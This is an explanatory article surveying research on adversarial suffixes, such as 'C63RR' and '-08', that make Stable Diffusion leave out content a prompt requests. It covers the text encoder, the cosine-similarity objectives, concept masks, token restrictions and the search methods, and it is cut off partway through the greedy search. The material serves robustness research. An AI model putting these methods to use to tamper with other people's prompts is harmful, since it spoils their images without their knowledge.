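# Adversarial token strings that suppress requested content in text-to-image diffusion models

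## How a prompt becomes an image, and what suppressing part of it means

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Adding a few meaningless characters to the end of the prompt can make the model leave out something the prompt asks for. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) gives an early example, using the prompt "A snake and a young man" and Stable Diffusion 1.4, a freely downloadable model from 2022. Appending "C63RR" makes the whole picture drift away from the prompt, while appending "-08" removes the man but keeps the snake.

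Both strings are non-words added to the end of the prompt, and researchers call such a string a suffix. All six words of the original prompt, including "man", are still there when the model runs. To see how a suffix can suppress a word without removing it, we have to follow the prompt through the model.

### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. Before any of them runs, a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of that vocabulary at about 50,000. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Common words mostly get one token each, so the snake prompt has six tokens, while odd strings tend to break into several.

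The text encoder takes exactly 77 positions, however short the prompt. The software puts a start marker before the prompt and fills the remaining positions after it with end markers. The first end marker closes the text and the rest are padding. By the count in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024), the snake prompt has one start marker, six words and 70 end markers. A five-token suffix replaces five of those 70 end markers.

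Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The encoder mixes information between positions, so a word's vector depends on its context. The vector for "apple" is different in "a photo of a green apple" and "a photo of a red apple", an example from Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025), *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*. The resulting prompt embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers in all, and is the only information about the prompt that the rest of the system receives.

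In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned images using contrastive learning. At each training step, the two networks turn a batch of images and captions into vectors. The training procedure then adjusts both networks so that each image's vector moves closer to the vector of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. A caption's vector therefore has to capture what distinguishes that caption from the others in the batch, but it doesn't have to record every word.

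"Closer" has an exact meaning here. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where the top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length makes no difference: (1, 0) has a similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1), and the same with (10, 10). Attacks on the text encoder use this quantity, computed on prompt embeddings, as the search score that they optimise before anyone makes an image.

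### From vectors to a picture

The image begins as random noise in a compressed representation called a latent, and a number called the seed determines that noise. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture, so one picture without a man in it is little evidence of suppression. At each step, the denoising network (a U-Net, in this model) estimates the noise in the latent and the sampler removes part of it. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

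The prompt enters through cross-attention, an operation that the network repeats in many of its layers. Each patch of the unfinished image yields a vector called a query, and each of the 77 text vectors yields two more, a key and a value. The network combines them as

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of a key. The product of a query and a key scores how well an image patch fits a text position. The softmax turns the 77 scores for a patch into positive weights that add up to one, and the patch receives the average of the values under those weights. Roughly, the keys settle where in the image a piece of content goes and the values settle what it looks like.

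An appended token can act on this in two ways. It brings its own key and value, and because the attention weights add up to one, any weight it gains for a patch is taken from the other positions. Koh and colleagues use this competition to remove unwanted content. They insert an extra vector beside the word for that content, and the vector takes attention in just the regions where the content would have appeared.

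The other way is through the end markers. Li and colleagues examined them with the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually produces a man in glasses. The glasses remained when they set only the vector for "glasses" to zero, and also when they zeroed only the end-marker vectors. The glasses disappeared only when they zeroed both, so either source was enough to produce them. They also filled the word positions with copies of a single end-marker vector, and the images kept much the same meaning. If the end markers hold a summary of the whole prompt, a suffix can alter what that summary holds about the man without changing the word "man".

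How much the padding affects the image depends on the model. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports tests on six generators in which the researchers replaced the padding vectors with "clean" ones, taken from an input of padding alone. They used 500 prompts with ten seeds each. In Stable Diffusion 2, the swap changed almost nothing. The distance between the two sets of images was 0.02, on a measure where lower means more alike, while images made from the padding without the words scored 31.09. Stable Diffusion XL did not use its padding either. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoising networks keep updating the text vectors while the image forms, did use the padding, but only during denoising.

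The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because version 1.4 was not among the six and the analysis treats CLIP's end marker as a special case. Li and colleagues worked with embeddings of the size that 1.4 uses, so their results are the better guide for that model. For Stable Diffusion 2, it seems more likely that a suffix works through its own positions and perhaps the end marker, and that the long run of padding has no effect.

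### Three kinds of attack

The snake example contains two different attacks. A whole-prompt attack, such as "C63RR", aims for any large departure from the prompt. A suppression attack, such as "-08", tries to remove one named concept and keep the rest. If the snake disappears along with the man, the suppression attack has failed, though the same picture could count as a success for a whole-prompt attack.

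A replacement attack swaps a concept named in the prompt for one the attacker chooses. Shahgir and colleagues turned a red panda in a forest into a car in a forest by appending "chained porsche" to the prompt. Replacement is harder than suppression alone because the old object has to disappear, the new one has to appear and the forest has to stay. The researchers count an image that shows both objects as a failure.

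Papers disagree on which of these attacks count as "targeted". Zhuang and colleagues call the whole-prompt attack "untargeted" and the suppression attack "targeted", because the latter aims at a particular piece of the prompt. Shahgir and colleagues use "targeted" only for replacement, and when they reproduce the removal of the young man they label it "untargeted". *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024) likewise calls an attack targeted only if it makes a chosen object or style appear, and counts a prompt for a dog that yields a cat as an untargeted success. Under that definition, removing the man would also be untargeted. A success rate for "targeted attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the paper uses.

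### When someone wants the content gone

Removing things from generated images is also an ordinary wish of the people who make them, and most research on "suppression" is about serving that wish. The commonest tool is the negative prompt, a second text that lists what should not appear. It relies on a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty text ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

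ε̂ = ε(∅) + *w* [ε(*c*) − ε(∅)],

with *w* usually well above 1. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty text, so that each step moves away from the unwanted content and towards the wanted. The user has to have access to that second input, and the method has side effects: Li and colleagues found that it often changes the structure and style of the rest of the picture.

Developers use concept erasure to retrain a model so that it stops producing a style, an object or nudity for anyone. The model then can't produce the erased concept even when a user later has a legitimate reason to request it. A suppression attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects one prompt at a time. It also removes content that the prompt's writer wanted, while a negative prompt removes content that the writer chose to exclude. The three techniques still overlap, because each changes the conditions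 under which the network denoises.

Asking a model to leave something out works badly. Li and colleagues ran a detector over 1,000 images for "a man without glasses" and got a score of 0.819 for glasses, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses". They attribute this partly to training data, in which many pictures of men include glasses that the captions do not mention. The problem persists in newer models. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that adding "without" or "no" can make a concept appear more often than leaving it unmentioned. Ko and colleagues also assembled 200 cases in which the generator FLUX habitually adds something the prompt did not request, such as a bathtub in "A bathroom". When people picked out the images that lacked the unwanted thing and still fitted the prompt, conventional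 negative prompting scored 36.44 and the method that Ko and colleagues propose scored 70.81. They were testing their own method, but the low score for the standard tool still suggests that it works poorly.

Charlie Chaplin's moustache is the most stubborn case. Ask Stable Diffusion for Chaplin without it and it nearly always appears anyway. Koh and colleagues traced this to the name. In the attention maps, the tokens for "Charlie Chaplin" are strongly active over the upper lip, so the moustache comes in with the name, and weakening the word "moustache" elsewhere in the prompt does not stop it. Their remedy changes the vector of the name itself:

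*e*\* = *e* + αδ,

where *e* is the vector for "Charlie Chaplin", δ is the vector for "mustache" and α is a negative number. The layer that turns text vectors into values is linear, so subtracting the moustache from the text vector subtracts the matching visual feature from what the image receives.

The moustache and snake prompts differ too much to show that gibberish succeeds where plain English fails. The young man has his own words in the prompt and stands apart from the snake, while the moustache is part of the person the user wants to see. A search procedure also selected "-08" for its effect, whereas the plain request is the first thing a user would type. Koh's result is still relevant because it shows that a shift in the prompt embedding can remove content without changing the generator's weights. Koh and colleagues can shift the vectors directly, but an attacker can shift them only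 by choosing tokens, which gives far less precise control.

### The attacker's position

The attacks in this literature assume an adversary whose main advantage is access to the generator's text encoder. These generators commonly use a CLIP text encoder exactly as released, so the adversary can download the same encoder and run it at will. Zhuang and colleagues call their attack "query-free" because it doesn't require running the complete image generator. The search uses only prompt embeddings, so the first image generated during an attack may be the one the victim generates.

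Zhang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as grey-box, meaning that the attacker needs access to the text encoder but not to the denoising network or decoder. Their attacker also has reference images from Stable Diffusion to guide the search and a classifier to check the outcome. In either case, the attack has to be built for the encoder that the target model uses. Shahgir and colleagues found that replacement suffixes built for Stable Diffusion 2.1 did nothing on 1.4, which has a different encoder, and vice versa.

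The attacker must also be able to add text to somebody else's prompt, and this assumption limits the danger most. It could hold for a shared prompt template or a plug-in meant to improve prompts before they reach the generator. But anyone who can append "-08" there can probably also delete "and a young man". The suffix is more useful than deletion only where something checks that the original words are intact, or where the attacker can add text but not remove it. Even then, the victim will see that the man is missing from the picture and find three strange characters at the end of the prompt.

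The realistic harm is therefore modest. These strings can spoil images, waste runs, and perhaps cause a batch of faulty pictures in an automated process that nobody inspects. Attacks that make a generator produce forbidden images are different and more serious, because in those cases the person typing the prompt is the attacker and wants the result.

So far, researchers have mainly used suppressing strings to diagnose models. Zhuang and colleagues built theirs to test how robust Stable Diffusion is, and traced its weakness to the text encoder. Shahgir and colleagues wanted attacks strong enough that a failed one would reveal something about the model's biases, not just a poor search. They state that producing true adversarial attacks was not a central aim.

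## What the attacker optimises

An attacker who can run the text encoder but not the image generator needs a number that separates good suffixes from poor ones. Zhuang and colleagues compute theirs from two prompt embeddings. Write *x* for the clean prompt, *x*′ for the same prompt with a suffix attached, and *E* for the text encoder. Their whole-prompt attack chooses *x*′ to achieve

min cos(*E*(*x*), *E*(*x*′)),

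where the suffix consists of five characters from the permitted set. At a cosine of 1, the suffix has done nothing. The lower the value, the further the suffix has turned the embedding away from the original prompt. The formula contains no preference about where the embedding should go instead, and a whole-prompt attack doesn't need one.

### Why the search needs no images

The formula does not include the image generator, so the attacker can score a candidate suffix by running the text encoder once on *x*′ and computing one cosine. *E*(*x*) is the same for every candidate, so it needs to be computed only once. Scoring finished pictures would require running the denoising network through all its steps for each candidate, probably with several seeds, and then having a person or another model judge the results.

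When Shahgir and colleagues built their replacement suffixes, they ran the search for 100 steps with 512 new prompts at each step. They therefore scored 51,200 prompts per attack, but generated only five images, to see whether the attack had worked.

Targeting the prompt embedding is a reasonable shortcut because a suffix can affect the picture only through that embedding. With a fixed seed, two prompts with identical embeddings produce identical pictures, so a suffix must change the embedding to change the picture. However, even a large change to the embedding may not change the picture, or may not change it in the way the attacker wants.

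Zhang and colleagues include reference images in the objective, using the similarity between images and text to guide the attacked prompt towards the object they want to appear. For a suppression attack, the equivalent reference images would show only the snake.

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) still uses the purely textual objective, minimising the same cosine similarity to attack Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, its attacker may also alter three characters inside the prompt before appending three more. In one example, "bicycle" becomes "bic)cle".

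### Which embedding?

*E*(*x*) could stand for the full prompt embedding or for CLIP's summary of the text. The full embedding has 59,136 numbers and is what the image generator receives. The summary is the single vector of 768 numbers at the first end marker, and CLIP's training matches this vector with images. An attacker could compute the cosine on either one.

The choice matters because CLIP's text encoder works from left to right. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so a suffix doesn't change the vectors of the words before it. In "A snake and a young man", the start marker and the six words keep their seven vectors. The suffix can affect only the remaining 70 positions, which include the summary vector. A cosine over all 77 positions also includes the seven unchanged vectors, which keep the value from falling as far as it otherwise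 might.

### Aiming at one concept

Nothing in the whole-prompt objective distinguishes the man from the snake. To aim at the man, Zhuang and colleagues first estimate which numbers in the embedding respond to him, and then apply the cosine to those numbers alone. They call these numbers steerable key dimensions. (Their abstract connects the term with the untargeted attack, but it is the suppression attack that uses them.)

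The estimate starts from *n* sentences that all end in the concept. For "a young man" they might be "A bridge and a young man", "A red car and a young man", and so on. Deleting the concept from each gives a second set of sentences without him. The attacker encodes both versions of sentence *j* and subtracts:

*d*ⱼ = *E*(sentence *j* with the concept) − *E*(sentence *j* without it).

Each *d*ⱼ is as long as the embedding and records what the concept added to that sentence. One such list is a poor guide, since it also reflects how a young man combines with a bridge in particular. The attacker therefore looks for dimensions that move the same way in every setting. For each dimension, count +1 for a sentence in which the number went up and −1 for a sentence in which it went down, then add up the results. The dimension goes into the mask *m* if the total, ignoring its sign, is large enough:

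*m*ᵢ = 1 if |Σⱼ sign(*d*ⱼᵢ)| > 0.9*n*, and 0 otherwise.

With ten sentences, a threshold of 0.9 means the signs must add up to more than 9. Nine matching signs and one opposite sign add up to only 8, so all ten must agree.

If the signs were independent coin flips, all ten would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. About 1.5 of the 768 dimensions in a summary vector would then pass by chance. In the full embedding, somewhat fewer than 115 of the 59,136 would pass, because positions before the deleted words do not change and so have no sign. A mask containing hundreds of the 768 dimensions would therefore reflect more than chance.

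The dimensions in the mask may not be specific to the young man. A dimension is selected if it shifts in a consistent direction when the mention of him is deleted, but every deletion also shortens the sentence and removes a person from it. Some of the selected dimensions may therefore track sentence length, or people in general. A useful control would be to delete other phrases of the same length and discard any dimension that also passes for those. The selection counts the sign of each shift and ignores its size. This stops one odd sentence from dominating the estimate, but a dimension that shifts slightly in all ten sentences enters the mask as easily as one that shifts a lot.

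With the mask in hand, the attacker goes back to the original prompt and chooses the suffix to achieve

min cos(*m* ⊙ *E*(*x*), *m* ⊙ *E*(*x*′)).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every dimension outside the mask becomes zero and drops out of the cosine.

### The two objectives on four numbers

A made-up four-dimensional embedding illustrates the difference. Suppose the clean prompt's embedding is (3, 2, 2, 1) and the mask contains the last two dimensions, which represent the man. Suffix A changes one of those two dimensions, while suffix B changes one of the first two, which represent the rest of the picture.

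| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine with clean prompt, all dimensions | Cosine with clean prompt, last two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 2, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| With suffix A | (3, 2, −1, 1) | 0.730 | −0.316 |
| With suffix B | (−1, 2, 2, 1) | 0.447 | 1 |

For A, the full cosine is (9 + 4 − 2 + 1) / (√18 × √15), or 0.730, and the masked cosine is (−2 + 1) / (√5 × √2), or −0.316. An attacker who minimises the full cosine chooses B, which keeps the man and damages everything else, while one who minimises the masked cosine chooses A.

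B does better on the full cosine because it reverses the first dimension, which is the largest. That dimension accounts for 9 of the clean prompt's squared length of 18, so flipping its sign changes the vector's direction a lot. Optimising the whole-prompt objective therefore tends to change whatever dominates the embedding, and the concept the attacker cares about may be a small part of it.

Suppose a suffix C gives (−3, −2, −1, 1). Its last two numbers are the same as A's, so its masked cosine is also −0.316 and the two suffixes score equally on the masked objective. But C also reverses the sign of both numbers that belong to the snake, and its full cosine is −0.852. Because the mask leaves the rest of the picture out of the objective, a suffix is not penalised for changing it, though five characters may not be enough to reach an embedding like C's.

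### Adding a destination

Shahgir and colleagues score a suffix partly by where it takes the embedding. Their search maximises

*S*(*x*′) = *w*ₜ cos(*H*(target), *H*(*x*′)) − *w*ₛ cos(*H*(input), *H*(*x*′)).

For the red panda, the input is "a red panda in a forest" and the target is "a car in a forest". The weights *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are both 1 in the replacement experiments. *H* pads a prompt to 77 positions, encodes it and flattens the 77 vectors into one, so it is clear here which embedding the score uses.

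In the published version, the labels are swapped in the sentence that introduces the formula. The first term's prompt is labelled the input and the second term's the target, which would send the search back towards the panda. The appendix has them in the right order.

Flattening lets the formula handle prompts of different lengths, but the formula still compares them position by position. "Red panda" takes two tokens and "car" takes one, so everything after the animal is one position later in the input than in the target. For example, "in" from one prompt lines up with "a" from the other. The attacked prompt also has suffix tokens where the target has end markers. With these mismatches, even an ideal suffix could hardly bring the cosine with the target to 1.

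The target term can reward a suffix for keeping the rest of the prompt's content, which the mask cannot do. Suppose that "A snake" on its own had the embedding (3, 2, 0, 0) in the four-number example, and that the attacker used it as the target with both weights at 1. Suffix A would score 0.93 − 0.73 = 0.20, B would score 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36, and C would score −0.93 + 0.85 = −0.08. A now scores higher than C as well as B, because the score rewards closeness to "A snake". The paper's test pairs do not cover this use, because the input and target sentences differ by exactly one noun, never by a missing phrase.

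### Setting the target weight to zero

To reproduce the removals of Zhuang and colleagues, Shahgir and colleagues instead set *w*ₜ to 0. (An appendix gives both weights as 1 "for all experiments", which cannot include these.) The first term vanishes and leaves

*S*(*x*′) = −*w*ₛ cos(*H*(input), *H*(*x*′)).

For any positive *w*ₛ, maximising this is the same as minimising the cosine similarity with the input. The search now has no target to move towards, so it aims only to remove content, not to replace it. With the suffix restricted to five tokens of ordinary keyboard characters, the search on Stable Diffusion 1.4 found "| 5 m? 4" for the snake prompt, which the researchers present as removing the young man.

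The paper does not make clear what "input" means at this point, and the score pushes away from different things depending on the meaning. If the input is the whole prompt, *S* becomes the whole-prompt objective, computed on all 77 positions, and does not single out the man. If the input is only "a young man", the search moves away from that phrase specifically.

The first reading seems more likely, because Shahgir and colleagues define the input as a full sentence everywhere else and call these removals "untargeted". The second would also fit poorly with flattening, since "young" would line up with "snake" and "man" with "and". However, the figure of the four removal examples marks the part to remove in blue. This could record what the researchers gave the search as input, but it could just as well be there to help the reader.

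How much the examples prove depends on whether the input was the whole prompt or the phrase alone. If it was the whole prompt, the search was not designed to remove the man while keeping the snake. The man may have been the easiest thing to remove, or the researchers may have chosen a suffix that happened to remove him. If the input was the phrase alone, the examples suggest that an attacker can target a concept without a mask. Either way, the examples do not replicate the masked attack, because the formula has no mask.

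### From a good score to a changed picture

The results in *CAHS-Attack* give some idea of how loosely the whole-prompt score is connected to the picture. Xia and colleagues ran several attacks on short and long prompts built from 1,000 ImageNet categories, and made 50,000 images for each test. The short prompts were "A photo of" followed by the category, and ChatGPT wrote the long ones. They recorded the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked prompts, and the CLIP score, which measures how well the images fit the text.

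On the long prompts, the genetic search from the 2023 paper lowered the text cosine from 1 to 0.797, but the CLIP score stayed at its unattacked value of 0.318. Two gradient-based attacks lowered the cosine to 0.806 and 0.781, and their images fitted the prompts slightly better than the unattacked ones did, with CLIP scores of 0.325 and 0.331. A fall of 0.2 in the text cosine can therefore leave the overall fit between prompt and image intact. Individual objects may still have disappeared, because an average CLIP score can miss the loss of a single object.

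Comparing attacks by their text cosine can also mislead. On the short prompts, one of the gradient attacks lowered the cosine to 0.522 and the genetic search lowered it only to 0.600, but the genetic search damaged the images more, reducing the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.257, compared with 0.269 for the gradient attack.

Larger drops in the text cosine do lower the CLIP score. The full attack by Xia and colleagues cut the text cosine to 0.185 on short prompts, and the CLIP score dropped to 0.149. But that attack also changes letters in the prompt's own words. When the researchers ran only the stage that appends three characters, the text cosine on long prompts fell to 0.799 and the CLIP score was 0.323, slightly higher than without an attack.

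One reason for the mismatch is that the cosine weighs each number only by its size, while the learned layers that make the keys and values can amplify some directions and shrink others. Padding may be another reason. "A red panda in a forest." with a five-token suffix leaves 63 of the 77 positions as padding, and *Padding Tone* found that Stable Diffusion 2 hardly uses its padding. If version 2.1 behaves the same way, most of the numbers in *S* come from vectors with little influence on the image. *S* can still guide the search indirectly, because the padding comes after the suffix and its vectors change with the suffix.

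A suffix that meets the masked objective may still fail to remove the man from the image. A low masked cosine means that the dimensions associated with him have changed as a group, but the word "man" keeps its original vector, and the image generator still receives it. In tests by Li and colleagues, the glasses still appeared without the end markers, so a suffix that alters only the later positions may leave the generator enough to draw the man, unless the suffix's own tokens also divert attention from the word. The score also does not depend on the seed, so a suffix with a given score may remove him from some images and leave him in others.

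Even a score that includes a target does not guarantee the intended image. When Shahgir and colleagues tried to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin, some images showed people in a forest, and others showed both a cabin and a backpack. Their 2023 preprint attributes these failures to the search getting stuck at a local maximum, where no small change to the suffix improves the score. But a suffix with an excellent score could also produce the wrong image. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the final score for each suffix alongside its images.

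## Which tokens the attack may use

These scores do not prevent a suffix from naming a different object. "Chained porsche" contains a make of car, and the resulting picture shows a car. In other successes listed by Shahgir and colleagues, "vintage mall cashier mannetups" moves an owl from a forest to a shopping mall, and "2 ': embarrassing robot thankfully" turns a dancing human into a robot. An image generator that draws a robot when the prompt contains "robot" has not clearly malfunctioned, so researchers have to keep such words out of the suffix to show that meaningless text can change a picture.

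Zhuang and colleagues limit the suffix to five characters. Shahgir and colleagues, in reproducing those attacks, limit it to five tokens that correspond to ASCII characters. ASCII is the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, with 95 printable characters including the space. CLIP's tokeniser makes the two limits quite different.

### Tracing two strings through the tokeniser

The tokeniser first converts the prompt to lower case, so "C63RR" and "c63rr" are the same input. It then splits the text into runs of letters, single digits and runs of punctuation. *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a translation of OpenAI's code, gives the example of "abc123", which becomes "abc", "1", "2" and "3".

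Next, the tokeniser splits each piece into single characters and adds an end-of-word mark, shown here as a raised dot, to the last one. It looks up every pair of neighbours in a ranked list of merges and joins the highest-ranked pair. The copy of the code in Towhee, a machine-learning library, repeats this step until no remaining pair is on the list. For example, "magnificent" becomes one token and "magnificently" becomes two.

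| Step | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | `C63RR` | `E$9\'` |
| Lower case | `c63rr` | `e$9\'` |
| Pieces | `c`, `6`, `3`, `rr` | `e`, `$`, `9`, `\'` |
| Characters with end-of-word marks | `c·`, `6·`, `3·`, `r` + `r·` | `e·`, `$·`, `9·`, `\` + `'·` |
| Tokens | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

Only the last piece of each string contains a pair that could merge. The string has four tokens if the merge list includes that pair and five if it does not.

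These five-character strings come to nearly one token per character because digits and punctuation break up the letters, whereas "hello" is a single token. A five-character limit therefore still allows a short word such as "horse", and the attacker has to check that the winning string doesn't spell a word.

The suffix also needs a space before it. Without the space, "man" and the "c" of "C63RR" would form a single run of letters, "manc", and the tokeniser would no longer process "man" as a separate word, even though the attack is supposed to leave that word intact.

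A search over tokens can also produce sequences that nobody can type. The end-of-word mark gives each character two tokens, one for the end of a piece and one for anywhere else. Shahgir and colleagues found the suffix "| 5 m? 4" for the snake prompt. It has no space between "m" and the question mark, which suggests that the search picked the "m" that belongs inside a word. If someone types this suffix, the tokeniser separates the letter from the punctuation and uses the word-ending "m", so the encoder receives a slightly different token sequence from the one the search scored. An attacker can guard against this by converting the tokens to text and back, then rescoring the result.

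### Keeping the search inside the permitted set

Shahgir and colleagues apply their limit when the search chooses candidates. For each position in the suffix, they compute the gradient of the loss, which is the search score with its sign reversed. The gradient contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, which has 49,408 tokens in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Each number estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position. The search keeps the five tokens with the lowest numbers, which are those estimated to reduce the loss most.

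The researchers restrict the choice by setting the gradient value of every token outside the permitted set to infinity before the search picks the five candidates with the lowest values. Suppose the values are −0.9 for "porsche", −0.7 for "car", −0.3 for "?" and −0.1 for "m", and the search keeps only two candidates. It would normally keep "porsche" and "car", but if both are set to infinity, it keeps "?" and "m" instead.

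The mask leaves the estimates for the permitted tokens unchanged. If none of these tokens is expected to improve the suffix, the search still keeps the five expected to worsen it least. The mask only stops forbidden tokens from being added, so one already in the starting suffix could remain. Shahgir and colleagues' preferred algorithm avoids this by replacing every suffix token in the first step. Their other algorithm changes one token at a time, so its starting suffix must contain no forbidden tokens.

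### How much the limit shrinks the search

With 95 characters, there are 95⁵ five-character strings, or about 7.7 billion. Lower-casing makes the 26 capital letters redundant, which leaves 69 characters and about 1.6 billion strings. The space is also excluded from the single-character tokens, because the tokeniser uses it only to separate pieces. Each of the remaining 68 characters has two token forms, so a permitted set that includes both has 136 tokens.

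| Choice for each of five places | Options | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|
| Any printable ASCII character | 95 | 7.7 billion |
| The same, after lower-casing | 69 | 1.6 billion |
| Single-character tokens, both forms | 136 | 47 billion |
| Any token in the vocabulary | 49,408 | 2.9 × 10²³ |

A computer that scored 10,000 prompts a second would get through the 1.6 billion lower-case strings in less than two days and the 47 billion token sequences in about eight weeks. Trying every sequence of five tokens from the full vocabulary would take more than 900 billion years. Exhaustive search is therefore a practical way to find the best five-character suffix for a prompt, but not the best suffix of five unrestricted tokens.

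Shahgir and colleagues put the unrestricted search space at about 10²⁴, roughly three times the correct figure. Their formula also swaps the base and exponent. It raises the number of suffix tokens to the power of the vocabulary size, which for five tokens would give a number with more than 34,000 digits.

### Forbidding words instead

An attacker could instead allow the whole vocabulary except for a few forbidden words. The same masking works, with infinity assigned only to those words. Shahgir and colleagues tried this while turning "a backpack on a mountain" into "a castle on a mountain". With the token for "castle" forbidden, the search used "palace", "chateau" or "fort", or spelled the word in fragments, as "cast le" or "ca st le". They report that the attack remained just as effective.

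Forbidding one token removes only about 0.01% of the possible five-token suffixes, so the search unsurprisingly finds a way around it. A longer list of forbidden tokens would help, but someone has to choose the tokens, and the list changes with every target. A list of permitted single characters avoids both problems.

Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, had already tried a much more thorough forbidden list. They searched for four-token prompts that would make Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce a chosen class of object, using an image classifier to score the pictures. To build the list, they tried every token in the vocabulary as a prompt on its own and excluded any token for which the classifier gave the target class a log probability above −3.0 (a probability of about 5%). At five images per prompt, their usual number, this means about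 250,000 images for a single class. They considered this too much computation and limited the test to 32 classes.

The search still succeeded for 19 of the 32 with the better of the two methods. A search counted as successful if the classifier ranked the target class first in most of five images. One successful prompt, "louisiana argonhilton deta", produced lizards, though none of its four tokens ("louisiana", "argon", "hilton" and "deta") did so alone.

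Excluding the obvious words probably made the task harder, even though the better method had higher success rates with the restriction (58.3% for ordinary classes and 60.0% for broader ones) than without it (18.5% and 42.0%). The rates aren't directly comparable because Maus and colleagues chose the 32 classes for the restricted search from those for which the unrestricted search had already worked. The restricted search failed on 13 of them, though some of the 13 might also have failed in a second unrestricted run.

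Their screening also let a related word through. In a harder version of the task, the attacker had to put the tokens in front of an ordinary prompt, and "fiji players hormoncaine a picture of a mountain" produced ballplayers. "Players" had passed the screening because it did not produce the target class when used alone. Testing tokens one at a time cannot rule out words that produce the target only in combination with others.

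### Does the string really mean nothing?

The restriction matters because a suppressed object can have two quite different explanations. If a suffix contains "porsche" and the image shows a car instead of a panda, the text encoder may have correctly encoded a prompt that mentions both. If "-08" removes the young man, the suffix names no other object that could replace him, so the result is much better evidence of a weakness in the encoder. It also helps to distinguish removing an object from replacing it, because Shahgir and colleagues found that strings of ASCII tokens could only remove objects.

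A string of keyboard characters can still have a meaning. "C63" is the name of a Mercedes sports car, and an encoder trained on web captions may well have learned it. If so, some of the drift caused by "C63RR" could come from the mention of a car. Maus and colleagues ran each token of their winning prompts separately. A similar check here would be to run "C63RR" as the whole prompt over many seeds and see whether it tends to produce cars. "-08" is harder to read as a name, so it is the more convincing example of a meaningless string.

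### Edits inside the prompt

Some attacks change letters in the prompt's own words instead of adding a suffix. A small edit can accidentally create a new word. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Robustness in Both Domains* on captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. They allowed two edits per caption, each inserting, deleting or replacing one character.

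In a caption describing a grizzly bear with grass in the background, the attack changed "bear" to "beer" and "grass" to "brass". In other captions, it changed a stop sign to a shop sign, bananas to bandanas, and "a surf board on a wave" to "a smurf board on a pave". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew what the altered captions described. It used a text encoder that the researchers had trained to resist small edits, but even a perfect encoder should interpret "beer" as the drink rather than as a misspelling of "bear".

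The edits look tiny because people compare words letter by letter, but changing one letter of a common word can replace its whole token. Rocamora et al. (2024) wrote in *Character-Level Robustness Should Be Revisited* that single-character attacks "easily maintain semantics". They tested these attacks on language models, including a film-review classifier. Altering one noun in a review seldom changes the classifier's verdict, but altering one in an image prompt can change the subject of the picture.

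The attack may not create any English word that was not in the original prompt, a remedy that Abad Rocamora and colleagues credit to *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs Against Single-Character Adversarial Attacks in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chanakya, Harsha and Singh, 2024). Under this rule, "grizzly" became "!rizzly" and "stop" became "scop". A few words, such as "grads" and "smurf", still got through because the dictionary used for the check did not list them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider the rule necessary for testing image generators and also apply it when training their encoders.

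Their code differs slightly from the rule they describe. It accepts an edit only if the edit reduces the number of English words in the prompt. It would therefore reject adding "-08" after a space, which neither creates nor removes an English word. It would accept joining "surf board" into "surfboard", even though this creates a new English word, because two words become one. The check suits edits that break words, but anyone testing suffixes would need to compare the words themselves instead of only counting them.

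Even under a perfect version of the rule, an edit would not be equivalent to a suppressing suffix. Changing "man" to "m!n" creates no new word, but it also removes "man" from the prompt. If the picture then has no man in it, the reason may just be that the prompt no longer includes the word.

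## How the search finds a suppressing string

An attacker can avoid almost all the work of an exhaustive search by settling for a good suffix instead of the best one. Zhuang and colleagues tried a greedy search, a genetic algorithm and projected gradient descent. Each can minimise either the whole-prompt cosine or the masked one, so an attacker who wants to remove only the young man can run the same search using the masked cosine.

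### One character at a time

A greedy search builds the suffix from left to right. It tries each permitted character in the first position, runs the text encoder each time, and keeps the character that gives the lowest cosine similarity. It then fixes that character and repeats the process for each of the remaining four positions. With the 69 characters that remain after lower-casing, this takes 5 × 69, or 345, runs of the encoder.

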